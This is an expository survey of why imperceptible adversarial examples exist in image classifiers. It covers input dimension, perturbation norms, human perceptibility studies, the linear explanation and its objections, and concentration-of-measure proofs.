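# Input size and the existence of imperceptible adversarial examples in image classification

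## Image size, perturbation size and what counts as imperceptible

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier (a program that sorts images into classes such as "cat" or "ship") mislabels it. Two research groups described such images independently in 2013. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice, yet the classifier sometimes assigns an absurd label with high confidence.

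Researchers disagree about why imperceptible adversarial examples exist. One explanation is the size of the input. A digital image is a long list of numbers, and an attacker who can change every number slightly can do more when the list is longer. Other researchers attribute the problem to the shape of the data or the way networks learn. It is hard to judge between these explanations without a way to compare changes to small and large images, and the usual measures of a change's size can be misleading for this comparison.

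### Images as points

A greyscale picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high can be written row by row as a list of 784 brightness values, each scaled to between 0 (black) and 1 (white). That list is a point in a space with 784 dimensions. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The length of the list is the input dimension, n, which equals width times height times the number of colour channels. All possible pictures of a given size fill an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and nearly all of them look like television static.

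Most of the research uses MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28×28, so n is 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour thumbnails of animals and vehicles at 32×32, so n is 3,072. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and at the common working size of 224×224 each photograph has 150,528 values.

A classifier labels every point in the cube, including those that look like static, and so divides the cube into regions, one for each class. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses these regions to define adversarial examples. An image x of class c has an ε-adversarial example if some point within distance ε of x has a label other than c. The difference between the two points is the perturbation, a list of n numbers, and ε is the budget, the largest size the perturbation can have. The definition does not refer to human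 eyesight, so a small ε stands in for imperceptibility.

Authors also differ on what counts as a wrong label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions. The classifier's label for the altered image may differ from its label for the original ("prediction change"), the true label of the altered image ("error region"), or the true label of the original ("corrupted instance"). The choice matters for theory because a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error region definition. In practice, the three definitions nearly coincide because classifiers are accurate and the perturbations rarely change what a picture shows.

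### Measuring a change

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with the ℓ2 norm or the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every value by up to ε at once.

The Euclidean length of a perturbation depends on the size of the image as well as on how much each value changes. Shifting every value by 0.01, a very faint change, produces a perturbation of length 0.28 on MNIST but 3.9 on ImageNet. Dividing the length by √n corrects for this and gives the root-mean-square change per value, called the per-pixel change from here on. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the square of this quantity, ε²/n, which is the mean squared error. Stating the per-pixel change in 255ths is convenient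 because ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels.

| Dataset | n | √n | Per-pixel change for an ℓ2 length of 1 | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Greatest ℓ2 length within that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 9.1/255 | 0.3 (76.5/255) | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 4.6/255 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528 | 388 | 0.7/255 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

A perturbation of length 1 changes a typical MNIST value by nine levels and a typical ImageNet value by less than one. If people cannot see a per-pixel change of 2/255, the attacker can use a perturbation of length 0.22 on MNIST, 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. This permitted length grows with √n, and most arguments about input size depend on whether the distance to the nearest error grows as fast.

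The per-pixel change in the table is an average. A perturbation of length 1 could instead turn a single black MNIST pixel white. The ranking of the usual ℓ∞ budgets also depends on the unit. Per value, the MNIST budget is about 19 times the ImageNet one. In ℓ2 length, the two are fairly close and CIFAR-10 has by far the smallest. A claim that one dataset is "harder to defend at its standard budget" therefore means little unless the unit is stated.

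### How attacks and adversarial training work

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method of 2014, changes the image in one step. Training reduces a network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives little probability to the correct label, and the attack raises it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of the n values increases. The attack uses only the signs of these rates and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L). It requires one gradient computation and works well as long as the loss rises roughly linearly over the distance ε.

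Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each, so it does not rely on a straight line. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the update as δ ← proj(δ + α·sign(∇L)), where δ is the perturbation so far, α is the step size, and "proj" clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. The attack starts from a random δ inside the budget. A common setting on CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so evaluators often run AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradient. Even then, the measured robust accuracy, which is the share of images still classified correctly, is only an upper bound on the true figure.

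Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead minimises the mean over images x of max L(x + δ), the worst loss that any perturbation δ within the budget can cause. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then adjusts the parameters to classify the attacked versions correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal step.

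Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured the effect with AutoAttack at several ℓ∞ budgets, whereas most papers report only one. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has the same image size and 100 classes, and a set of photographs of 200 bird species at 224×224. The figures are the percentages of test images that the network still classified correctly.

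| Images and network | Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | standard | 91.7 | 39.2 | 6.5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | adversarial | 74.4 | 68.3 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | standard | 70.9 | 14.4 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | standard | 73.7 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | adversarial | 34.6 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 13.4 | 4.6 |

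Comparisons between datasets cannot isolate the effect of n. At 1/255, the standard network's accuracy is almost zero on the bird photographs but still 39% on CIFAR-10. The bird photographs have 49 times as many values, but the bird experiments also used a different network and only about 6,000 training images. The difficulty of the classes also matters a good deal, since accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only 14% even though its images have exactly as many values as those in CIFAR-10.

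### What people notice

Researchers have mostly assumed that perturbations within their budgets are invisible. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 measured perturbations with pixel p-norms. Half of those did so because earlier papers had, and none of the 27 gave evidence that the norm matched human vision.

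Redgrave and Czajka are among the few who tested the budgets on people. They showed each of 330 online participants 50 images: ten bird photographs at 224×224, each in a clean version and four versions attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw examples of clean and attacked images, then judged whether each image had been perturbed. They nearly always missed the weakest attacks, but they spotted the perturbation more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255.

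Sen and colleagues instead showed participants a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat at 299×299 (n = 268,203) and had them press a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just tell the picture from the original. Of 68 people, 42 passed the attention checks. For a PGD perturbation of the macaw, the median participant stopped at an ℓ2 length of about 1,049 on the 0–255 scale. Dividing by √n gives a per-pixel change of 2/255.

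A rule of thumb from image compression gives a similar threshold. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* cites earlier work in which people could see no change when the peak signal-to-noise ratio exceeded 40 decibels and a condition on structural similarity was also met. Forty decibels corresponds to a per-pixel change of 0.01, or 2.55/255.

For attentive viewers of ordinary photographs, the threshold of visibility seems to lie between 2/255 and 4/255. If so, none of the three usual budgets is safely imperceptible. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 is at the upper end of that range, and most people who look for the perturbation will see it. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is visible to a large majority on photographs, but applying that result to 32×32 thumbnails is an extrapolation. The MNIST budget of 0.3 changes pixel values by up to 76 levels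 and leaves obvious grey speckle all over the black background, though the digit usually stays readable.

In other studies, perturbations were harder to notice. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of original and attacked images on a scale from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The mean rating was below 2 for every budget up to 8/255 and above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. The study left out budgets below 1/255 because a display rounds such changes away. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that participants who were told to look for perturbations among 25 attacked and 25 clean pictures flagged 27.4% of the attacked ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

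That is far from Redgrave and Czajka's 80%. Some of the difference must come from the task, since their participants saw the same bird five times and could compare the images. The rest probably comes from the attacks.

### Where norms fail as a stand-in for visibility

A second experiment in the same paper on black-box attacks also suggests that perturbations with the same budget can differ considerably in visibility. Ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. Because each participant had to choose exactly half the pictures, these percentages only rank the attacks and don't measure how often people would detect each one.

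Sen and colleagues measured the discrepancy in ℓ2. When they moved every value of the macaw by the same amount, the median participant noticed only at a length of about 4,402, or 8.5/255 per pixel, which is four times the length at which the PGD perturbation became noticeable. The position of a change also matters. Changes to 288 red values became noticeable at 62 levels when they were scattered over the cat, but at 37 when they were around its eyes. On the panda, people noticed a change to a central square at a lower strength than a change to the whole picture. Neither norm explains this, because at equal strength the change to the whole picture is larger in ℓ2 and the same size in ℓ∞, so people should have noticed it at a lower strength or at the same one. Background texture makes a similar difference. Shafahi and colleagues show an attacked photograph of an ox in which an ℓ∞ perturbation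 is clearly visible in the smooth sky, while a perturbation of a few pixels blends into the grass.

Images within the same distance of their originals can also differ in whether people still recognise them. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked a total of 399 participants across three studies to name what they saw. In one study, every attacked CIFAR-10 image lay at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 6 from its original, a large change of 28/255 per pixel. People correctly named 89% of the images when the attack started from a version chosen to look similar to the original and 57% when it started from one chosen to look dissimilar, compared with 93% of clean images. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, they correctly named 79% and 36% respectively.

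A change that looks minor can also produce a large distance. In the examples that Sharif and colleagues show, a small rotation or shift of a thumbnail gives an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.8 and alters nearly all of the 3,072 values. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found an MNIST 7 and 9 only 3.2 apart in ℓ2, closer than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. The ℓ∞ distance between those two digits is 0.996, which helps to explain why MNIST research can use a budget as large as 0.3. But according to Towards Data Science's *Adversarial Examples*, the average ℓ∞ distance between MNIST images is about 1 whether or not they show the same digit.

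Some perturbations within a standard budget change which object people see in an image. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained classified 73.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255 and misclassified 2,629 attacked images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label those 2,629 images and could not reliably label 727 of them. In about two fifths of the 727, most of the human judges saw the same wrong object as the network, although the paper introduces its subject as robustness to "imperceptible perturbations". The panel was very small, and attacks on adversarially trained networks are more likely to produce changes that are meaningful to people.

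A faint change can still affect what people see. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed about 390 people per experiment two altered versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255, and people had no time limit. They chose the version that the networks favoured a few percentage points more often than chance.

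Some measures match human perception better than norms do. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared people's judgements with LPIPS, a distance between a neural network's internal responses to two images, and found a correlation of 0.94. LPIPS tracked perception better than ℓ2 even when the network was untrained. Researchers studying input size still use norms, mainly because their theorems are stated in terms of them. Per-pixel change is probably adequate for comparing one kind of attack on the same photographs at several sizes, but it is a poor measure for comparing different attacks.

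### Three meanings of "threshold"

Papers on this subject use the word "threshold" for quantities that have little to do with one another.

The most common kind of threshold is the perturbation budget at which a given classifier fails. Each image is some distance from the nearest region that the classifier labels incorrectly, and the threshold is the budget at which, for instance, half of the correctly classified images become vulnerable. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it is a little under 1/255 with standard training and between 4/255 and 8/255 with adversarial training. Each threshold is specific to one trained network at one image size.

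A second use is to estimate the input size above which an imperceptible perturbation is enough to cause an error. Suppose that a typical image of any size lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from an error, and that people don't notice a per-pixel change of 2/255. The attack then becomes imperceptible once the per-pixel change, 1/√n, falls below 2/255. This happens at n of about 16,300, which corresponds to a colour image about 74 pixels on each side. The threshold depends on the assumption that the distance stays fixed. If the distance grows in proportion to √n, the attacker needs the same per-pixel change at every size and there is no threshold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that attacks get easier as images grow, but the theories differ on how the distance scales and why.

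The word can also mean the number of directions an attacker needs. If an attacker may only add and subtract multiples of k fixed patterns, then with k = 1 they can search only a single line through the image, and with k = n they can reach any point within the budget. The smallest k for which the search usually finds an error is somewhere in between. It depends on how much of the space around an image is misclassified and how those regions are positioned, and it can be far smaller than n.

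## The linear explanation and the first objection, 2013–2018

The argument that input size causes adversarial examples dates from 2014, a year after researchers first reported such images. Both the argument and the first serious objection to it concern the simplest image classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results.

### The discoveries of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would make a classifier give an image x a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1. Because this problem cannot practically be solved exactly for a neural network, they used a standard optimiser to lower a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until the label changed.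 They found a nearby adversarial example for every image they tried.

They reported perturbation size as the change per pixel. For each MNIST classifier, the figure below is the average smallest change that reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. For AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, it is an average over 64 photographs. Regularisation penalises large weights to discourage a classifier from fitting its training data too closely.

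| Classifier | Test error | Per-pixel change |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear, weak regularisation | 7.4% | 0.062 (16/255) |
| MNIST, linear, medium regularisation | 9.4% | 0.10 (26/255) |
| MNIST, linear, very strong regularisation | 20% | 0.14 (36/255) |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.6% | 0.058 (15/255) |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.5% | 0.065 (17/255) |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | not given | 0.0065 (1.7/255) |

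Only the ImageNet perturbations are small enough to be imperceptible. Their ℓ2 lengths are much closer, at about 1.6 for the smaller MNIST network and 2.5 for AlexNet, assuming AlexNet's input had the usual 150,528 values. This is roughly what we would expect if the distance to the nearest error does not grow with √n. But the comparison is weak evidence because the images and networks differ in many other ways.

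Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near every image, much as a rational number lies near every real number. They suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks made such pockets possible. A classifier like this could exist. For example, one that gives the wrong sign to every rational number and the right sign to every irrational one would almost never fail on a randomly drawn number, yet would have an error arbitrarily close to each. But the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange classifier. It also fits poorly with their finding that perturbations carry over between classifiers. Perturbations made for the larger two-layer network caused the smaller one to misclassify 20% of the images, whereas random noise with a greater per-pixel change (0.1) caused no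 errors.

The other discovery came from computer security, where attackers had long reworded spam to get past filters. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) changed an input step by step, following the gradient of the classifier's score downward. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files, but they also got a linear support vector machine (SVM) to classify a handwritten 3 as a 7. A linear SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed to leave as wide a margin as possible. Biggio and colleagues allowed the image's grey levels to change by up to 5,000 in total, an average of 6.4 per pixel, and did not claim that the change was invisible.

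The SVM in the 2013 paper was linear, although *Wild Patterns* (2017), a later history of the field, describes these digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers. This matters because security researchers at the time increasingly thought that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade than linear ones, while Szegedy and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to nonlinearity.

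### Many small changes to a linear score

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ and chooses one class if the score is above a cutoff and the other if it is below. Adding a perturbation η to the image changes the score to w·x + w·η, so the attacker tries to make w·η as large as possible in the desired direction.

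Suppose no value may change by more than ε, an ℓ∞ budget. Each term wᵢηᵢ is then at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches this maximum by setting ηᵢ to +ε where the weight is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The total change in the score is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), which equals εmn if the weights have an average magnitude of m. This change is proportional to n, while the budget does not depend on n, so a large enough image should let the attacker cross the cutoff with changes that are individually negligible.

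If the average weight is 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by one grey level (1/255), the score moves by 0.03 on an MNIST-sized image and by 5.9 on an ImageNet-sized one. In logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, a shift of 5.9 multiplies the odds of the wrong class by about 365.

The same sum explains why random noise has so little effect. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel and the change in the score grows only as √n. When the weights are similar in size, an attack aligned with them is therefore about √n times as effective as noise of the same strength, or 28 times for MNIST and 388 times for ImageNet. This advantage over noise does grow with input size, and the later objections do not apply to it.

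Goodfellow and colleagues first supported the argument with linear classifiers. A logistic regression model distinguished MNIST 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and changing every pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of its weight raised the error to 99%. This is the strongest possible attack on a linear classifier when each pixel can change by at most 0.25. Changes of that size are close to the usual 0.3 for MNIST and so plainly visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they were acceptable because almost all the pixels are either ink or background.

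They then applied the idea to neural networks through the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient in place of w. Common networks consist largely of linear operations because these are easier to train. At the same budget, the attack gave a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On ImageNet, a change about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered GoogLeNet's label for a photograph.

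Other results in the paper fit the linear view. A maxout network trained with random changes of ±0.25 misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 17.9% for one trained on attacked digits. As the attacker moved further along the gradient sign direction, the network gave wrong labels over long continuous stretches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Radial basis function networks, which are much less linear because they respond strongly only near stored examples, misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

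None of these experiments varied the input dimension n. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) infers from the linear view that every linear classifier should have adversarial examples and that the problem should get worse as n rises. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a fast linear attack works. Their explanation requires this result, but the result doesn't test either prediction.

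Researchers have also disputed whether networks are linear between an image and its adversarial version. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, more than a line in a random direction does, and concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because the attack only needs the loss to keep rising along the line, and the number of regions does not measure how much the slope changes between them. The crossings do show that a single gradient cannot describe the whole path exactly. The algebra of a single weighted sum also cannot establish whether the gradients of deep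 networks grow with image size.

### The score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the linear argument considers the growth of only one term in w·x + w·η, the attacker's contribution w·η. If the pixels and weights have the same distribution for a larger image, w·x is also a sum of n similar terms, so it also grows in proportion to n. The attacker can move the score further, but the score starts proportionally further from the cutoff, so the attacker needs the same change per pixel as before.

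They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s at the original 28×28 and at 200×200, which multiplies the number of pixels, n, by 51. They enlarged the digits by linear interpolation, filling in new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours, and then added random noise of up to ±0.05 to every pixel at both sizes. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7% at each size. They then perturbed every test image along the weight vector, increasing the ℓ2 length of the perturbation until the SVM misclassified 99% of the images.

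| Image size | n | Test error | ℓ2 length for 99% error | Per-pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 784 | 2.7% | 4.6 | 0.164 (42/255) |
| 200×200 | 40,000 | 2.7% | about 31 | 0.155 (40/255) |

The required length grew almost sevenfold, nearly as fast as √n, so the change per pixel stayed almost the same. If the length had stayed at 4.6, the change per pixel at the larger size would have been 0.023, or 6/255. Tanay and Griffin concluded that high-dimensional problems are not necessarily more prone to adversarial examples, and their result clearly supports this for these images.

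It covers a narrow case, though. The pixels added by interpolation gave the SVM no new information for telling a 3 from a 7. The added noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but it was faint compared with the differences in handwriting. Tanay and Griffin also note that weaker regularisation would have given a lower error rate. With the strong regularisation they used, the weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, and enlarging the images does not make that difference any fainter. Later researchers tested neural networks on enlarged MNIST images.

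A second example in the paper shows that a linear classifier with many inputs need not have adversarial examples. Each image is 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weigh all the pixels on the right about equally. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the entire right half mid-grey, a per-pixel change of 90/255 over the whole picture. People would also place the resulting image halfway between the classes.

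Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, made the same objection independently and acknowledged an earlier statement of it. He described the score that the attacker must overcome as a "moving target" because, as n increases, the vectors w and x both get longer and images lie further from the boundary. He also stated as a theorem that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples under any of the usual norms. This claim is too strong because his proof allows pixel values to be any real number, so some images lie arbitrarily far from the boundary. Real pixel values have limits, and the existence of distant images does not protect those near the boundary.

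Dube rejected the linear argument but kept the link with input size, which he explained geometrically. If a classifier assigns one class to all the points in an n-dimensional ball of radius R, and the images are spread evenly through the ball, their average distance from its surface is R/(n + 1). This distance is small because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. When pixel values are bounded, R can grow at most in proportion to √n, so the average ℓ2 distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Dube extended the result to regions of other shapes using the fact that a ball has the smallest surface area for its volume.

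The weak point of Dube's argument is the assumption that images are spread evenly within their regions. The radius of any region inside MNIST's cube is at most 14, half the cube's longest diagonal, so Dube's bound puts the average distance to the boundary at no more than 14/785, or 0.018. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for their smaller MNIST network were about 90 times as long. Real digits evidently lie much deeper inside their regions than randomly scattered points would. Dube himself says later in the paper that images of a class vary in a limited number of ways, so the assumption of ever-growing dimension is wrong.

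### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin attributed the extreme fragility of some linear classifiers to the angle of the boundary rather than to dimension. They compared linear classifiers with the nearest centroid classifier, which averages the images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. Its boundary lies midway between the two averages, at right angles to the line joining them. If another linear classifier's boundary passes through the same midpoint but is tilted by an angle δ, its distance from each class average is cos δ times that of the nearest centroid boundary, and approaches zero as δ approaches 90°.

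A boundary can tilt this far and still classify well if the images hardly vary in some direction, for example because a patch of the background is always nearly black. Tilting the boundary towards that direction changes the label of almost none of the images, but it lets an attacker cross the boundary with a small change. Tanay and Griffin derived a formula for data with a bell-shaped distribution. With a variance of 1 in the useful direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of images but brings the boundary more than six times closer to the class averages.

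They argued that training produces such tilts when a classifier overfits, meaning that it uses accidental details to separate its training images. They trained SVMs on the original 28×28 digits with seven strengths of regularisation. The deviation angle was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and 83° with the weakest, and accuracy on new digits was best in between. As regularisation weakened, the perturbation changed from a visible blend of a 3 and a 7 to faint speckle, like the perturbations for deep networks, even though n stayed at 784. The linear classifiers in the 2013 experiments follow the same pattern, since stronger regularisation more than doubled the perturbation needed to fool them but made them considerably less accurate.

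Preprocessing had a more extreme effect. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data to give every direction equal variance before training an SVM, its test error was 1.5%, lower than in the enlargement experiment, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its classification. Much of that fragility came from rounding errors, which the rescaling had magnified into apparent signals. Even so, the example shows that n alone does not determine the size of the perturbation.

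Tanay's *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, a shorter account for general readers, calls high dimension "neither necessary nor sufficient" for adversarial examples. This is correct for linear classifiers, since a boundary can tilt even in two dimensions. But the article also explains that overfitting by tilting is possible when the input has many dimensions and the data vary little in most of them. Larger images may well have more such directions, so input size can contribute to adversarial examples without causing them on its own.

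Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that deep networks also overfit through a nonlinear form of tilting, but conceded that nobody knew how to regularise them effectively. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that penalising the weights of a maxout network either stopped it from fitting the training data or brought no benefit.

### When extra pixels help the attacker

The linear argument and the objection rest on different assumptions about what happens to the classes as images grow. The following calculation illustrates this with invented images.

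Suppose each image has n independent pixels, which average μ above mid-grey in one class and μ below it in the other. Each pixel has noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.2. (The example ignores the few values that would fall outside the range from 0 to 1.) The best classifier adds up all the pixels, measured from mid-grey, and checks whether the total is positive. The total averages nμ in the brighter class, and its standard deviation is σ√n, because independent noise partly cancels. Accuracy depends on the ratio of the two, μ√n/σ, and is 99.9% when the ratio is 3.09.

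If accuracy stays at 99.9% while n grows, μ must equal 3.09σ/√n, so the difference between the classes becomes fainter in each pixel. To bring a typical image to the boundary, the attacker shifts every pixel by μ towards the other class. The shift is about 20/255 at 8×8, 5.6/255 at MNIST's size, 2.8/255 at CIFAR-10's and 0.4/255 at ImageNet's. It falls below 8/255 near n = 390 and below 2/255 near n = 6,200. The ℓ2 length of the attack is 0.62 at every size.

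Copying each pixel of the 8×8 images 2,352 times raises n to 150,528. The copies share the same noise, so the extra pixels don't cancel any more of it. The average total and its standard deviation both grow by a factor of 2,352, and accuracy stays at 99.9%. The attacker still needs to change each pixel by 20/255, but the ℓ2 length of the whole change rises from 0.62 to 30. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits behaved almost exactly like this.

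Goodfellow and colleagues held the average weight fixed and did not consider the starting score. In the example with independent pixels, the starting score grows as √n and the attacker's influence grows as n, so the attacker's relative advantage grows only as √n. Tanay and Griffin instead held the distribution of pixel values fixed, which keeps μ constant. With independent pixels, keeping μ at its value for 784 pixels would make the task implausibly easy at 3,072 pixels, with an error rate below one in a billion. Their assumption is therefore natural for enlarged copies of images, but much less so when each pixel adds new evidence.

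A small amount of shared noise removes most of the attacker's gain from larger inputs. If the noise in every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.01, the change needed for the same accuracy is 16.7/255 at n = 784 and 15.8/255 at ImageNet's size. Noise common to all the pixels never averages out, so the difference between the classes has to stay large enough to be detected despite it.

The closest published support comes from regression, where a model predicts a number rather than a class. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) proved that adding inputs to a linear model can make it more robust or more brittle. Under some conditions, the error under attack grows without limit while the ordinary test error goes to zero, which they attribute to growth in the norm of the weights. They also found that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks can behave in fundamentally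 different ways. In the simple case of independent pixels, if the weights are scaled so that typical scores stay at +1 and −1, an ℓ∞ attack with a fixed budget moves the score by an amount that grows with √n, but the effect of a fixed ℓ2 budget does not depend on n.

The deciding assumption is that added pixels bring independent evidence about the class, which would let a classifier stay equally accurate while relying on ever fainter differences. This is partly true of photographs. Neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another, but a sharper picture also contains new detail such as fur or fabric. Obvious differences, such as the outline of a ship against the sky, do not get fainter at higher resolution, so a classifier that relied on them alone would not become more fragile with extra pixels. A classifier that also added up thousands of faint cues could become both more accurate and easier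 to attack.

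## Proofs that errors lie close by in high dimensions, 2018–2019

The dispute over linear classifiers depended on the weights that training produces. In 2018, several groups of researchers tried to find results that don't depend on such details. They proved that if images follow certain distributions, every classifier has errors close to nearly every image once the number of dimensions is large. The proofs all use a geometric fact called concentration of measure, and differ mainly in their assumptions about images.

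### Concentration of measure

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, the band within 0.1 of the equator covers a tenth of the surface. In 784 dimensions, the same band covers 99.5% of the surface, and in 3,072 dimensions it covers all but about three parts in 100 million.

The reason is that the squares of a point's n coordinates must add up to 1. For a random point, each square averages 1/n by symmetry, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, which is 0.58 on a globe but 0.036 in 784 dimensions. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so in high dimensions it is nearly always tiny. The same is true however we tilt the equator.

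In high dimensions, a half sphere together with all the points within 0.1 of it covers almost the whole sphere. Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality of 1951 extends this to other shapes. If a set covers at least half the sphere, its ε-expansion (the set plus every point within a distance ε of it) is at least as large as that of a half sphere. Nearly every point therefore lies close to any set that fills half the space, a property mathematicians call concentration of measure. If a classifier mislabels half the space, then nearly every point is close to a mislabeled one.

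### The two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with known true labels. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. Half the points lie on the sphere of radius 1 and half on the sphere of radius 1.3.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so that its true label could not change. The attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The outer sphere is 0.3 away, and the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the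 training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors. In 100 dimensions, the mean distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have errors near most points. It squares its hidden units, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 axes. The network is perfect only if every coefficient is between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. With unlimited training data, all its coefficients were in this range and it had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. (The paper gives 325 of 500 in one place and 394 in another, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.) A random point has a small component along every axis, so coefficients that are too high cancel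 out those that are too low. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards the axes where the boundary is most distorted.

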